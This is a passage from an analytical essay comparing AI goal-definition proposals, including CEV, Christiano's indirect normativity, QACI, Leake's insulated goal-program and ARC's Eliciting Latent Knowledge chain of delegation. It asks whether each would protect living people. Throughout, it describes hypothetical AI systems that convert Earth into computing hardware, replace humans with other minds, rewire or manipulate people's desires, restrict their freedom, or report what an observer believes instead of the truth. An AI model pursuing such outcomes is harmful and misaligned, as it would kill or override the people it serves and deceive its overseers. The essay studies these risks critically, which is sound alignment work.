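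If an AI had taken its goal from the British population of 1950, a short period of reflection might have left the hostility to gay men in place. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds that designers who choose a running time have replaced the question of what is right, which people have thought about for thousands of years, with the question of how long to run the simulation, about which nobody has strong intuitions. The essay allows that the simulated person's views might eventually settle, in which case the exact length would matter less.

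Muehlhauser and Williamson think CEV can tolerate some mistakes because it is a way for an AI to learn what is valuable, and only has to be accurate enough to produce what Yudkowsky calls a "Nice Place to Live". The designs with frozen or counterfactual people have less room for error because the verdict defines the goal. An analogy that Sobel takes from the philosopher David Enoch shows the difference. We charge a watch's battery because we want the watch to match a time that doesn't depend on it. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery would not make it wrong. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is Christiano's U would be bound by the verdict even if it resulted from contempt for the living.

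In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith questions whether anyone should treat a verdict as binding in this way. He examines idealizing subjectivism, the view that what you should value is determined by what an idealized version of you would value. This had been something like his best guess about ethics, but he worries about circularity, indeterminacy and passivity. You might consult your idealized self about which idealization to trust, but you would first have to choose an idealization. Several reasonable choices may give different answers. And if you treat your values as something to discover, you may neglect to decide what to be, which is part of having values.

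Carlsmith concludes that people can choose how much authority to give to the attitudes of hypothetical beings. If Anna learned that her idealized self wanted her neighbours dead, she could take this as a reason to stop deferring to that self. Designers have the same freedom until they launch the AI. After that, an AI whose goal was to carry out the idealized people's verdict would have no reason to reject it, and the living people affected would have no authority to overrule it.

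### Happier minds from the same resources

The extrapolated people could also endorse the death of the living without contempt for them. They might conclude that the best world is the one with the most happiness, and that other minds could produce more happiness than humans can from the same energy and matter. They would then favor replacing living people with those minds.

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine an immensely powerful genie that enforces whatever moral theory it receives. A genie told to maximize pleasure might fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasant experience it can have. A genie told to minimize human suffering might painlessly kill everyone. Muehlhauser and Helm take people's dislike of these outcomes as evidence that human values include more than pleasure or the absence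 of pain. Partly for that reason, they recommend extrapolated preferences as a more promising basis for an AI's goal.

But they rely on the dislike people feel before reflecting at length. Some philosophers have studied the objections to maximizing pleasure for years and still defend the theory. In a survey by Schubert and colleagues, a single paragraph about the long-term future shifted respondents' judgements. This doesn't show that the extrapolated people would favour replacement, but it makes that hard to rule out.

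Replacing living people with new minds is a bigger problem than it may seem for the argument that protecting people would take few resources. The sunlight reaching Earth carries roughly 170,000 trillion watts, and a human brain uses about 20. If other minds could run on the same power as a brain, that sunlight could support about a million of them for every person now alive. Suppose the extrapolated people add up everyone's happiness but count a living person's happiness a thousand times as much as a new mind's. A million equally happy replacements would still outweigh the living person by a thousand to one.

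Weighing the same concerns differently gives the opposite answer. Suppose the extrapolated people give 1% weight to how well the living do and 99% to total happiness, and score each as a share of the best achievable. Killing everyone to use the Earth's share of the Sun's light for new minds would add less than a billionth to the happiness score, but would cut the score for the living from its maximum to zero. After weighting, the loss is more than ten million times the gain, so these people would protect the living.

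Even a small amount of concern for people alive now may be enough to protect them, but a great deal may not be, depending on the rule the extrapolated people use to combine it with their other values. People who say they care about strangers usually haven't decided which rule they would use, and we can't infer it from knowing that a frozen user is kind.

Ideal-advisor theories have a reply to the worry about replacement. A+ has to say what would be good for A, and replacing A with someone happier does nothing for A. Advice given for A's own sake has to leave A alive to benefit from it, unless death would be better for A. Christiano's deliberators face a broader question, since they may score the AI by whatever they come to think matters. The user in QACI likewise decides what makes one action better than another. A good deliberator might choose to answer the narrower question, but neither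 formula requires it.

### Safe but not free

Sobel begins his 2009 paper with a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart. She doesn't know that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be unhappy. Her idealized adviser, who would know this, would want her to want something else. A friend with the same knowledge could warn her and then accept her decision, but an AI acting on the adviser's wishes could prevent the marriage by arranging for the man to take a job in another city.

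A powerful AI could also change a person's feelings. Railton's account concerns what A+, the idealized version of a person A, would want A to want, and the easiest way for an AI to satisfy A+ might be to produce those desires in A directly. Advice ordinarily works through a person's own judgement, which limits what an adviser can bring about. An AI that carries out the advice itself could remove that limit.

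In an extreme case described by Muehlhauser and Helm, a machine that maximizes the satisfaction of human desires might do better by rewiring everyone to be content lying quietly on the ground than by building a world that suits the desires they have, because people's desires are inconsistent and satisfying one person can mean disappointing another. Basing the AI's goal on the values of past or hypothetical people removes this motive to change the desires of living people. But if the extrapolated people concluded that contentment was what mattered, acting on their values could still require the same rewiring.

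Shemmer gives a less extreme example. Imagine that a man's fully informed self converts to a religion. The evidence allows this but doesn't require it, so an equally rational person who knew the same facts could decide not to convert. The informed self then wants the actual man to convert too, but the actual man has no reason to, even if he learns of this wish. Long deliberation could involve many choices of this kind, and the deliberators could come to want everyone else to make the same ones.

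As a minimal protection for autonomy, Shemmer proposes that an adviser shouldn't give advice the actual person could not reasonably accept even in principle. The person need not understand the justification for the advice, as long as someone they have good reason to trust could. Without such a justification, Shemmer says, advice becomes an imposition. He also lets the adviser recommend a loss of autonomy if the adviser can justify it.

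This rule would exclude the conversion, but it might not protect the woman who wants to marry. Her best friend could look at the evidence and agree that the marriage would be a mistake. The friend's agreement is a sensible standard for advice, because the woman can still ignore it. If an AI acts on the advice, though, the rule would need to protect her right to refuse even when her friend and the AI are both correct.

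One defence of the extrapolated people is that knowing how lives go well should include knowing what it is like to have someone else run your life. They would know how people resent this, and might see that a marriage someone chose badly can be worth more to that person than a better one arranged by others. Some people already put freedom above welfare in this way, but the experiments by Bartling and colleagues found a larger group who cared only about welfare.

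It seems easier for extrapolated people to conclude that the living should be restricted than that they should be killed. They could care deeply about the living and still restrict them, if they were confident enough about what was good for the living. They wouldn't need to feel contempt for the living or believe that happier minds should replace them.

### Deliberators with nothing at stake

A QACI user who realizes she is hypothetical might not understand the people in the outside world very well, even if Leake is right that she could still have reason to influence it. A person who will never again face illness, old age or the need to earn a living may gradually come to understand less about people who do.

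Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that people value things as they do largely because of the very limitations that a full-information account removes. An evening with an elderly parent matters partly because few such evenings remain. The deliberators in Christiano's design have unlimited time and can bring back a lost colleague by running another copy. After ten thousand years, they would still know that people outside die and don't return, but they might no longer feel why that matters so much.

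Idealized deliberators would face no consequences if they misjudged what living people can bear. A legislator who votes to ban a medicine, by contrast, may need it one day and will have to meet constituents who need it now. The deliberators could simulate living people and ask them what they can bear, which would help a great deal, but they would have to decide to do this and then take the answers seriously.

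On the other hand, detachment is often a qualification for judging. A judge who owns shares in a company shouldn't hear a case against it. Roderick Firth's 1952 ideal observer theory, which is related to the ideal-advisor view, makes disinterestedness one of the features of the observer whose reactions settle moral questions. People who can gain nothing from Anna's house have no selfish reason to take it. But the deliberators would decide which principles to apply and nobody could hear an appeal, whereas an ordinary judge applies laws that other people made and a higher court can reverse the decision.

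Designers have some control over how detached the deliberators become. They could choose people with strong ties to others and simulate bodies that get tired and hungry. QACI's repeated day may already limit detachment, because the user in each run has her ordinary memories and a family she expects to see again, and no single user spends ten thousand years away from normal life. If the notes from earlier runs began to recommend something monstrous, a user who had just come from her ordinary life might refuse to continue.

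She might also find the notes convincing. After thousands of runs, they could contain excellent arguments that she had no time to check, written for her by people who think and write as she does. Repeating the day keeps her feelings from gradually eroding, but it protects her judgement less.

### A minority that wants others harmed

If relying on one person is too risky, designers could extrapolate the values of everyone alive at a certain moment and combine the results. Muehlhauser and Williamson mention a suggestion of this sort by Nick Tarleton, in which each person's preferences are extrapolated separately and the extrapolated people then negotiate a single utility function for the AI. This might look like the safest arrangement, since almost everyone would presumably want protection for themselves.

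Thomas Cederborg, a critic of CEV, objects that negotiation of this kind can give extra power to people who want others harmed. A negotiator who wants the others to suffer can make failed talks terrible for them, so they will accept a lot to avoid failure. Someone who wants more land for himself has limited leverage, because the others don't lose much if talks with him fail.

How much they accept depends on what happens when talks fail. Suppose there are 100 extrapolated people, and that if they can't agree, the AI follows the wishes of one of them chosen at random. Ninety-five want everyone to be free. The other five want the 95 to suffer. With made-up numbers, where zero means not existing for the 95, the outcomes could be worth this much to each person:

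| Outcome | Each of the 95 | Each of the 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is free and unharmed | 100 | 0 |
| The 95 suffer as much as the 5 want | −10,000 | 100 |
| Talks fail and the AI picks one person at random | −405 | 5 |
| The 95 agree to suffer less | −100 | 20 |

The third row averages a 95% chance of freedom and a 5% chance of the worst outcome, so its value to each of the 95 is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 10,000 = −405. The five reject freedom for everyone because it is worth nothing to them, while failed talks are worth 5. Both groups prefer the last row to failed talks. The 95 would therefore agree to an outcome that they consider worse than not existing, although they outnumber the five by 19 to one.

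The five have this power because they want to hurt people so severely. If the worst outcome they wanted were a tenth as bad, failed talks would be worth 45 to each of the 95, and they would refuse the compromise. The minority doesn't have to be large, either. With one hostile person in the original 100, failure would be worth −1 to each of the others, still slightly worse than not existing.

When the negotiators are frozen people, those born later have no delegate. A minority might want later generations punished for abandoning its religion. The other delegates might dislike this but agree to it in exchange for concessions on a question they care about more. The people who would be punished couldn't offer anything to prevent it.

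Designers could remove the leverage by changing what happens when talks fail. If failure left everyone free and unharmed, it would be worth 100 to the 95, who would then reject any deal that hurt them. But the designers would need a definition of harm that the minority couldn't exploit. Some in the minority might sincerely claim that living alongside unbelievers harms them, and the designers would have to settle such disputes before running the AI.

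The AI could instead act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes CEV as following what people would want to whatever extent most of them would predictably want the same things. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. A minority of five people in 100 could not get its way under this rule. But the rule offers no protection against a hostile wish that most of the extrapolated people share, and people whose wishes are not extrapolated would have no vote to change the majority.

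Extrapolation might also remove the wish to cause harm, if most hatred comes from error. But the example shows that under some bargaining rules, harm is still possible even if 99 people in 100 converge on not wanting it. A design with a single, carefully chosen user avoids the negotiation, but if the designers are wrong about that user, there is no majority to outvote the user.

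## The view that survival inside the computation is enough

In August 2022, before QACI, Leake published a design called the insulated goal-program, in which the AI would turn the whole physical world into computing hardware. Killing everyone and using the Earth's resources this way would seem a complete failure to protect the living, but she accepted it because she hoped that people, or at least their values, would survive in the software.

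### A program as the goal

The design has two tasks. The first is to build a very capable AI whose only goal is to run a particular program, called the goal-program, exactly as written. The second is to write a goal-program worth running. It might contain a good world for people to live in, or a search for one, such as a group of simulated researchers with as much time as they need.

The AI in Christiano's design or in QACI only estimates what a computation would output, but this one has to run its program. It needs hardware to do that, and its goal doesn't require it to spare anything it could turn into more hardware. Leake expected it to fill the universe with computronium, which is matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible.

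She thought an AI that will run the goal-program at any cost would have the advantage of preventing a later, dangerous AI from destroying the world. If a careful group instead built a safe AI that does very little, a careless company might build a dangerous one six months later and destroy the world anyway.

The program is "insulated" because the AI has no reason to interfere with what happens inside it. Suppose designers train a neural network to recognize good worlds, then tell a superintelligence to build whatever the network scores highest. The network is only roughly right, so the superintelligence would probably find something worthless that scores highly. If the same network instead compares simulated worlds inside the goal-program, the AI gains nothing from a high score. Leake suggests making the program fully deterministic, as she later did in QACI. She also supposes that the AI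 would not waste much computation on altered versions.

In *goal program bricks*, published the same day, Leake listed parts that such a program might use and noted that designers could test and improve many of them separately. The parts include emulations of people and places for people to live together indefinitely. If nobody can scan a brain, or if running emulations risks too much suffering, designers might have to use neural networks that roughly represent human values instead. Another part is a search through possible programs for one that contains a good world. Leake warned that such a search can find "demons", programs with harmful aims of their own. So the goal-program could still produce an attacker itself, even though the AI outside has no motive to attack it.

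Ideally, Leake wanted the program to take as input the state of the world before the AI changed it. The program might also simulate Earth again, recover its whole population, and let them into a good world once one was ready. Quantum computers might make this computationally feasible, especially if they can quickly solve problems that ordinary computers cannot, as most computer scientists believe.

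### Would anything have to be destroyed?

One reader of Leake's proposal had always assumed that people would turn the universe into computing hardware and live in it as uploads, which are minds copied from brains into software. This reader had thought only about which virtual world they wanted, and had not considered that people might care about the state of the physical world and not just their own experiences.

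Another commenter once favoured a design like this but came to think it would not work. Nobody knows how to write the goal-program, and the most obvious way, uploading a person, would probably become possible only after very capable AI arrives. The commenter thought that if designers did have a good imitation of a person, they should use it differently. They could let it consult copies of itself about parts of a hard question, an arrangement known as HCH, and use the answers to guide an AI directly.

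People judge outcomes reliably only within a certain range, and the commenter argued that an AI that optimizes too hard will go beyond it, to outcomes that people rate highly by mistake. Many copies of a person working together could judge a wider range of outcomes than one person can. An AI that stayed within that wider range would already be aligned, without turning the world into hardware. The commenter also doubted that reflection would ever produce a final goal fit for an AI to pursue without restraint, and expected a series of better approximations instead.

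If this is right, everything that a goal-program built on simulated researchers needs could also help people where they already are, which removes the main reason for accepting the destruction. But the commenter did not explain how a restrained AI would stop the careless company six months later, a problem that Leake's design does address.

The same commenter thought that nobody knew how to build an AI whose goal is to run a program. A third participant replied that a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism shows how, at least to a very rough approximation. One difficulty is defining when a physical object is running a program. Under a contrived enough interpretation, the atoms jostling in a rock could count as running almost any program, and the AI could then satisfy its goal by doing nothing. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, describes agents whose hypotheses cover computations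 as well as physical states. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines roughly which computations the physical universe executes, so the AI's goal can refer directly to which programs run.

About a year later, Kosoy reviewed *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* and found it still largely up to date. She said the strongest objection was that the theory's monotonicity principle appears to conflict with human preferences. Under this principle, roughly, running an additional computation can never make an outcome worse, but most people would say that simulating someone being tortured does. Every solution Kosoy knew of required accepting something philosophically strange. The conflict may not matter for an AI that only has to run one program, but it would matter if the AI also had to avoid creating simulated people who suffer.

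### Whether the person inside is the person who died

Suppose the program contains a woman who has Anna's memories and character and believes she is Anna. Anna has survived in the program only if this woman is conscious and is Anna in whatever sense matters.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is the best-known defence of the second claim. Parfit imagines a machine that destroys his body while recording the state of every cell, and another machine on Mars that uses the recording to build a replica from new matter. In a variation, the scanner leaves the original alive but damages his heart. He can then talk to his replica, knowing that he himself will die within days, which makes it hard to believe that he and the man on Mars are the same person.

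Parfit replied that what matters in survival is that someone in the future is connected to him by memory, intention and character, whether or not that person is him. The replica is connected to him in this way, so he concluded that his situation was about as good as ordinary survival. By this standard, an accurate re-creation of Anna in the program would preserve nearly everything she had reason to care about in her own survival. A gap of a thousand years while the AI built the hardware would make no difference to her.

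The philosopher Susan Schneider disagrees. She thinks someone who replaced enough of their brain with computer hardware could end their own life and leave a different being behind. She also points out that a program can run on many machines at once, whereas a person cannot be many people. If the AI ran two copies of Anna, they could not both be her, and neither would have a better claim to be. It would be odd if a single copy were Anna only because the AI had not started a second.

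A reader discussing *Merging with AI would be suicide for the human mind*, an excerpt from Schneider's book, was unmoved by its argument. The reader wrote that any radical solution to mortality seemed to have some counterintuitive result, and that having an AI simulate their memories and personality seemed the second-best outcome, though they would still be dead. This is a reason to welcome re-creation after a death that nobody could prevent, but a much weaker reason to let an AI kill you.

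Parfit's replica has an ordinary brain made of cells, so his example doesn't cover the step from a brain to a computer, which Leake's design needs. A commenter on *What are the actual arguments in favor of computationalism* (the view that a mind is a kind of computation) accepted such a replica but was unsure about a computer. They cited calculations that quantum effects in the brain disappear too quickly to matter for thought, and concluded that a machine that copied only the brain's non-quantum properties would preserve their identity. They would expect an equal chance of coming out as the original or the copy. They thought some artificial machine could probably host an uploaded mind, but left open whether software on ordinary computer chips would preserve identity, even if it behaved exactly as the original had.

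No test of behaviour could show whether Anna had survived, because the woman in the program would report surviving either way. Designers would therefore have to launch while still uncertain. If they were, say, 80% confident that accurate re-creation is survival, they would be accepting a one in five chance of killing more than eight billion people.

### People who would refuse

Leake's design takes that gamble for everyone, not only for the people who would choose it. A commenter on *goal program bricks* objected that only the person concerned can determine how well a situation satisfies their values, and that a world in which someone makes decisions for everyone else is already lost. The commenter was not sure whether Leake's suggestions would let someone decide for everyone else, but the insulated goal-program seems to, at least at the moment of launch. The comments also included a call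 for enforceable rights for the dead and the unborn, who cannot give or refuse consent.

A farmer might want her actual land to go to her actual children, and her neighbour might believe that uploading is death. The reader who had always assumed a future of uploads recognized that "bioconservatives", who oppose such changes to human life, would object, but did not expect them "to win the universe". That prediction about who will have power doesn't settle whether the AI would wrong them.

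A defender could say that these people would be glad once they woke up in the program, but even if Parfit is right, their later approval would not amount to consent. A surgeon who operates on a patient against his will has overruled him, however well the patient feels afterwards. If Schneider is right, the people who woke up would not be the ones who had refused, and could not forgive anything on behalf of those who had.

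In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick gave another reason for refusing. He imagined a machine that could give someone any experiences they liked, and thought that people would decline to plug in because they want to do things, not just experience doing them. Leake's world would be better than this machine, since it could contain other people and real friendships. When Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine that they had been living in such a machine all along, roughly half said they would stay. People may be attached to the life they know. That attachment would help them settle in the program if they already lived there, but it would give people alive now a reason to stay on Earth.

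The program would lose very little by sparing those who refuse, since the Earth gets only a tiny share of the Sun's light. The AI would destroy them because its goal does not include them and their atoms would be useful. To add an exception, the designers would have to define "leave these people alone" so precisely that a superintelligence could not satisfy the words while defeating their purpose. The design was appealing in large part because it avoided such definitions.

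### Safety and freedom after death

If being re-created counts as surviving, people inside the program could in principle be both safe and free. The AI would protect their hardware from every outside threat, since its only goal depends on that hardware. But it would protect a badly written program just as firmly, and would keep it running even if a mistake left everyone inside in misery. Leake suggests putting overseers in the program who could stop or change the plan. They would need good judgement and enough authority to correct mistakes.

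The inhabitants could also endanger themselves. The participant who recommended infra-Bayesian physicalism warned that they might create an unaligned AI and lose their world to it, although preventing this seemed achievable. Preventing it would mean restricting what they could build, and the designers would have to choose those restrictions, or who could set them, before launch. A deterministic program need not take away anyone's freedom, because people could still act for their own reasons, but they could not leave, and they could change the rules of their world only as far as the program allowed.

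None of this helps people whom the program leaves out. Leake's fallback hope was that human values would survive even if people did not. A program containing a hundred simulated researchers might preserve those values perfectly without including anyone else who was alive at launch. Anna would not be protected just because happy strangers shared her values. If the researchers decided later whether to bring her back, her survival would depend on what they wanted after long reflection, and she would be dead in the meantime.

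### What an incomplete record leaves out

To bring Anna back, the program would need enough information about her. Leake suggests including a copy of as much of the internet as possible, which could help reconstruct particular people. Suppose Anna has written a million words online, or about 50 million bits of text. A human brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections. Even if each connection held only one bit, her writing would contain about one two-millionth as much information.

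Much of the rest is common to all human brains, and an AI could fill it in from general knowledge. But it would have to leave out, or plausibly invent, whatever was particular to Anna and never recorded, such as a conversation with her grandmother that she never mentioned to anyone. Parfit thought that psychological connections come in degrees, so even by his standard a reconstruction from incomplete records would be partial survival at best. More than two billion people don't use the internet, and the program would have far less information about most of them.

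A complete scan of the world would be better, but only the AI could make one, and then its choices would affect the program and end the insulation. An AI that cared only about running the program might supply whichever record took the least computation to process, and one that needed information about people might have its own reasons to prefer records to living people. The designers would need to specify the correct record precisely enough to rule out any other, as QACI is meant to do for a single file, and keep it current. A year-old record would omit about 130 million babies born since, so if they were killed, they would not survive even inside the computation.

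Simulating history from the laws of physics would not require a full record, and would include people who died centuries ago. Leake says only that this would be useful if the computing time turned out to be reasonable. The program would also have to find our Earth among all the histories that quantum chance allows, and a copy of the internet could help with that too. Before it reached anyone now living, the simulation would have to run through every past famine and plague. If Anna can survive as a simulated person, then the simulated people in those famines and plagues would really suffer through them again.

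## The proposal to define the goal through living people under protection

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a definition of the goal in which Anna reflects for herself, alive and under an AI's protection, whereas in the insulated goal-program simulated researchers might one day decide whether to bring her back. The AI considers possible futures in which people stay safe and think at their own pace. Each person hands the task of judging to a slightly later person, and the AI acts on what it predicts the last of them would conclude.

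The definition is in an appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ARC's first technical report. ARC presented it as a sketch that was not fully precise or necessarily desirable. The purpose was to show how much an AI could do for people if it honestly answered simple questions.

### Honest answers to simple questions

The report's running example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault monitored by a camera. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the picture looks normal, the AI may know the diamond is gone while the people watching the screen do not. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training the AI to tell them.

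Rewarding the AI for answers that people judge correct may not be enough. It could learn to report what is true, or what a person watching the screen would believe. Both produce the same answers whenever people can check, so the training examples don't distinguish between them. When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

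The definition of the AI's goal assumes that someone has solved this problem for plain questions such as whether Anna is alive and has eaten. The AI doesn't have to explain ideas that nobody yet understands, or settle borderline cases. ARC reasoned that if it ever becomes unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

Even this is a lot to assume. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at roughly 50%, and ARC did not expect a formal definition of the problem until someone had solved it. Ward, Rapoport and colleagues (2026) have since stated the problem formally using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of how an agent's decisions, its goals and the facts around it affect one another. A precise statement makes proposed solutions easier to check, but the 2021 definition requires an AI that someone has actually trained to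 answer honestly.

### One chain of delegation

Anna can say whether she would like to eat tomorrow, but she can't say today whether some alien form of life would have moral value, because she may lack the concepts to think about it clearly. The definition uses judgements like the one about eating to find someone who can make judgements like the one about alien life.

Suppose the chain starts with Anna on a Monday, and the AI is considering whether to lock the door tonight. Each plan leads to a different possible Anna on Tuesday. Monday's Anna can use the AI's honest answers to find out what happened to each of them and decide which she would rather trust with her decisions. In ARC's example, the person behind the unlocked door has missed a meal and the other has eaten, which favours the locked door. She judges only how the day went and doesn't try to work out where each choice would lead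 in the long run.

ARC didn't say whether the lock is meant to keep intruders out or to keep the person in. Anna could ask, and if she minds confinement more than hunger, she can choose the version of herself who missed a meal over the one who is confined.

The Anna she chooses is H₁, the first delegate. H₁ then chooses among the possible people of Wednesday and later. Since H₁ doesn't exist yet and may never exist, the AI predicts her choice. She chooses H₂, who chooses H₃, and the chain continues for a very long time. People usually choose a near-future version of themselves, since they tend to trust those, but Anna may pick someone else if she is about to die or thinks another person would decide more wisely. A woman born forty years after the launch could therefore become one of the judges, which neither PreDCA nor QACI allows.

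The last delegate, H_limit, can draw on everything that people learned along the way and can have opinions about the far future that Anna could not have formed. On Monday, the AI takes the action that it predicts H_limit would like best. In a fuller version, each delegate also rates the world around them, so the AI uses ratings from every stage and not only the last. Because the future is uncertain, each delegate would actually choose among probability distributions over people. ARC thought the resulting questions about how to combine the delegates' views were difficult but solvable.

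Small mistakes can add up over so many steps. A chain with one link a day needs about 11,000 links to cover thirty years. At a made-up rate of one uncorrected error per 10,000 links, the chain would have only about a one in three chance of avoiding any such error. ARC answered that ordinary life carries the same risk, because what people do today affects who they will be tomorrow, and they have no other way of becoming wiser. Anna can also be as cautious about change as she would have been without an AI. But this AI acts from the first day on its prediction of what she would conclude over the next thirty years, whereas in ordinary life people have to live through those years before they can act on their conclusions.

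### Why Christiano changed the definition

Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and AI safety, asked Christiano what was wrong with the 2012 version. Christiano's main concern, which Dai had raised at the time, was that an AI capable of gaining power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition. A lesser concern was that the hypothetical people in the definition would be very unlike anyone in the real world and might reach conclusions that were bad, or at least different from ours.

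He designed the new version around predictions that an AI should find easier. Some are simple predictions about people, such as that Anna would rather not starve. The others are predictions about the future that any AI seeking power would have to make. An AI that gathers resources for later copies of itself, which will do the same for still later copies, already has to reason about a long line of successors. To serve Anna, it would also need to understand what she means by being safe and how she wants to change.

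The AI would need to know very little about what H_limit wants. ARC hoped the AI could keep people safe, acquire influence useful for many purposes, and let people decide later how to use it. Those people will be unhappy to find themselves powerless, whatever they come to value.

### Protection as a condition of the process

Under older definitions, such as the one in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, whether the AI protects Anna depends on the verdict it predicts. In the chain, her safety matters from the first link. Monday's Anna won't choose a starving successor if she can have a healthy one, and a dead successor can't judge anything. The process can't continue unless people stay alive, and the AI can recognize this without predicting the outcome of any moral argument.

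The change also weakens Sobel's worry that an idealized adviser might think the actual person better off dead. Each delegate has lived only slightly longer than the one before and still has to live through the next day, so none judges from a distance whether ordinary life is worth living. After thousands of links, delegates could still become as remote from Anna as Sobel's adviser, but everyone earlier in the chain would have had a chance to object.

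How much freedom people keep depends on how much the delegates care about it. ARC's stated aim would leave people a lot of freedom. In the discussion *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, a participant worried about AIs that amplify wishes people would rather not have, including some people's wish to hurt others. Someone who was apparently working on ARC's plan replied that AI should give people time, space and safety to work out what they want, while keeping options open. They said people should decide for themselves when AI becomes part of that process, and shouldn't have to accept its influence just to keep up with competitors. They added that every proposal they had seen for AI to replace ordinary moral deliberation seemed really bad.

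That reply doesn't deal with the man who still wants to hurt his neighbour after taking all the time he needs. ARC's sketch describes an AI acting for a single person, although ARC thought it would apply almost unchanged to a firm or a group of friends. If the AI acts for Anna, Ben is safe only to the extent that Anna and her successors care about him or he has a capable AI of his own. This again raises the question of how much people care about strangers, although Anna at least lives in the same world as Ben and may need his cooperation.

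Protection also has to leave the AI enough resources to compete. ARC assumed that an AI could keep people safe and fairly happy without much difficulty while it carried out complex plans to gain influence. If protecting people took a large share of its resources, it could lose to a rival AI that protected nobody, and it would then be unable to protect Anna. ARC also assumed that people would accept a future in which AI mostly provides the basics and waits for them to make up their minds.

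### Keeping the judges apart from the AI's conduct

This proposal makes living people the judges again, so the AI might gain by changing them, a problem that the frozen and counterfactual designs avoid. In a competitive economy, for example, it may be hard for the AI to earn money for Anna and much easier to make her delighted with very little.

ARC proposed to prevent this by separating the person who evaluates a future from the people who live in it. A judge in one possible future would ask the AI what it predicts will happen in another. Suppose that in the second future, the AI has drugged Anna into contentment and lost all her savings. The judge would learn about both, and Anna's contentment would raise the AI's score only if the judge thought it worth having.

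The separation makes protection less direct. Delegates choose safe futures for themselves, but the AI's real actions may lead to a future that none of them lives in. People in that future are protected only if the judges want them to be. The judges' preferences may also differ from those of anyone there, which ARC acknowledged as a serious complication. Suppose the chain ran through a future in which Anna became devout, but in the real future she lost her faith. The devout Anna's successors would then judge how the AI should treat the Anna who lost her faith. Christiano's reply to Dai suggests he would limit this problem by using judges who are very similar to the people who will really exist, and ideally indistinguishable from them.

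Separating judges from outcomes also doesn't help if something has already influenced the judge. In an example from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a brilliant marketer chooses a ten-second advertisement because it will make the person who watches it devote themselves to paperclips five years later. Nothing in those five years looks wrong to that person, and honest answers to simple questions wouldn't expose the trick, because people can't distinguish between chance and a clever plan they don't understand.

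ARC's idea was to compare many versions of the same person. Suppose Anna could have seen any of 1,000 advertisements that look equally harmless to her, and only one would make her love paperclips. If the 999 Annas who saw the other advertisements give an ordinary future a score of 50 and a future full of paperclips 0, and the remaining Anna gives them 0 and 100, the ordinary future averages 49.95 and the paperclip future 0.1. The AI would prefer the ordinary future even if the real Anna saw the bad advertisement, and nobody would have to detect the manipulation.

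To use this against a hostile advertiser, the AI would have to consider both its own options and what the advertiser could have done. ARC was unsure whether even an AI that was honest about everything else could answer such questions.

Averaging also gives the wrong answer when good judgement depends on unusual conditions. ARC imagined that a slight change in the composition of the air drives people mad, too gradually for anyone to notice. Most possible atmospheres would then cause madness, so averaging would favour the verdicts of people who had gone mad. ARC proposed letting the AI give more weight to conditions like those to which people are adapted. When in doubt, the AI might isolate people from some changes or agree with other AIs to make changes slowly. These measures could keep Anna's judgement sound, but they would give the AI some control over what she may encounter, which she might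 regard as a loss of freedom.

### Dai's objections

Dai doubted that the new predictions would be as easy as Christiano hoped. The delegates choose their favourite successors from all the futures under consideration, so after many choices the chain might reach a person in a future that is extremely unlikely by the AI's estimate. Such a future may have strange features that make its people hard to predict. An AI can seek power without being good at these predictions, because it only needs to understand likely futures.

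Christiano answered that he meant delegates who closely resemble the people the AI will actually bring about, and that he was wary of very alien delegates for much the same reasons as Dai. The AI would also reason about distant delegates only in general terms, without predicting in detail what they say. Such a chain would work well, but people choosing the successors they like best have no particular reason to choose probable ones. Some further rule would have to keep the chain close to what is likely, even though it would sometimes overrule a delegate's choice.

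Dai also asked how anyone could get H_limit's opinion about what Anna should do on Monday, since H_limit would be busy with their own life. The AI could imagine copying H_limit into a virtual room and explaining Anna's situation, but the copy would know it wasn't in the real world, and Christiano had wanted to avoid judges who know they are hypothetical.

Christiano's preferred approach was to ask all the delegates only what they want their own future to be like, much as they might give instructions to their AI. But by the time someone gives an instruction, the AI may be unable to carry it out. Suppose the AI follows a plan that keeps Anna comfortable for ten years but gains it no influence. In the eleventh year she asks it to protect her town from a development that will ruin it, and the AI can't, because other AIs already control everything that matters. Anna couldn't see the problem coming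 because her life was pleasant until then.

The AI deals with this on Monday, while it is still planning. It predicts that the plan will fail Anna in the eleventh year, "backs up", and looks for a plan that leaves it able to help her. Anna in the eleventh year doesn't know that her request has this effect. But the AI can back up only from failures it predicts. If it misses the problem and follows the bad plan, Anna will discover the mistake when it is too late to undo.

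The method also depends on people saying when something has gone wrong, but they may have a reason to keep quiet. Suppose that in a possible future, Anna learns that her AI let a nearby town be destroyed in the third year to gain an advantage over a rival. Her daughter was born in the tenth year. If Anna says the AI should have acted differently, it will choose another plan on Monday, and neither this Anna nor her daughter will ever exist. If she understands this, she may say she is satisfied.

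Christiano agreed that he didn't know how to handle such cases. He thought any approach would have a problem if people came to regret how they themselves reflected early on. The problem is more specific to this definition when people object to what the AI did but prefer to keep the world they have. More generally, people might look for signs that a possible future is their own and favour it for that reason.

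If people consistently preferred the future they lived in, the AI could no longer learn from their judgements that it should have taken a different path. It would then have little incentive to gather the influence it needs to defend people, since even those in a badly defended future would prefer that future to the alternatives. Christiano saw no way to restore the incentive without giving up the separation between judges and outcomes, which is meant to prevent manipulation. He thought that many other ways of defining an AI's values have a worse form of this problem, for example when human overseers rate their own world far above the alternatives. He also thought that proposals which seem to avoid the problem do so by being vague about what "values" means.

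### A plain ban on harm

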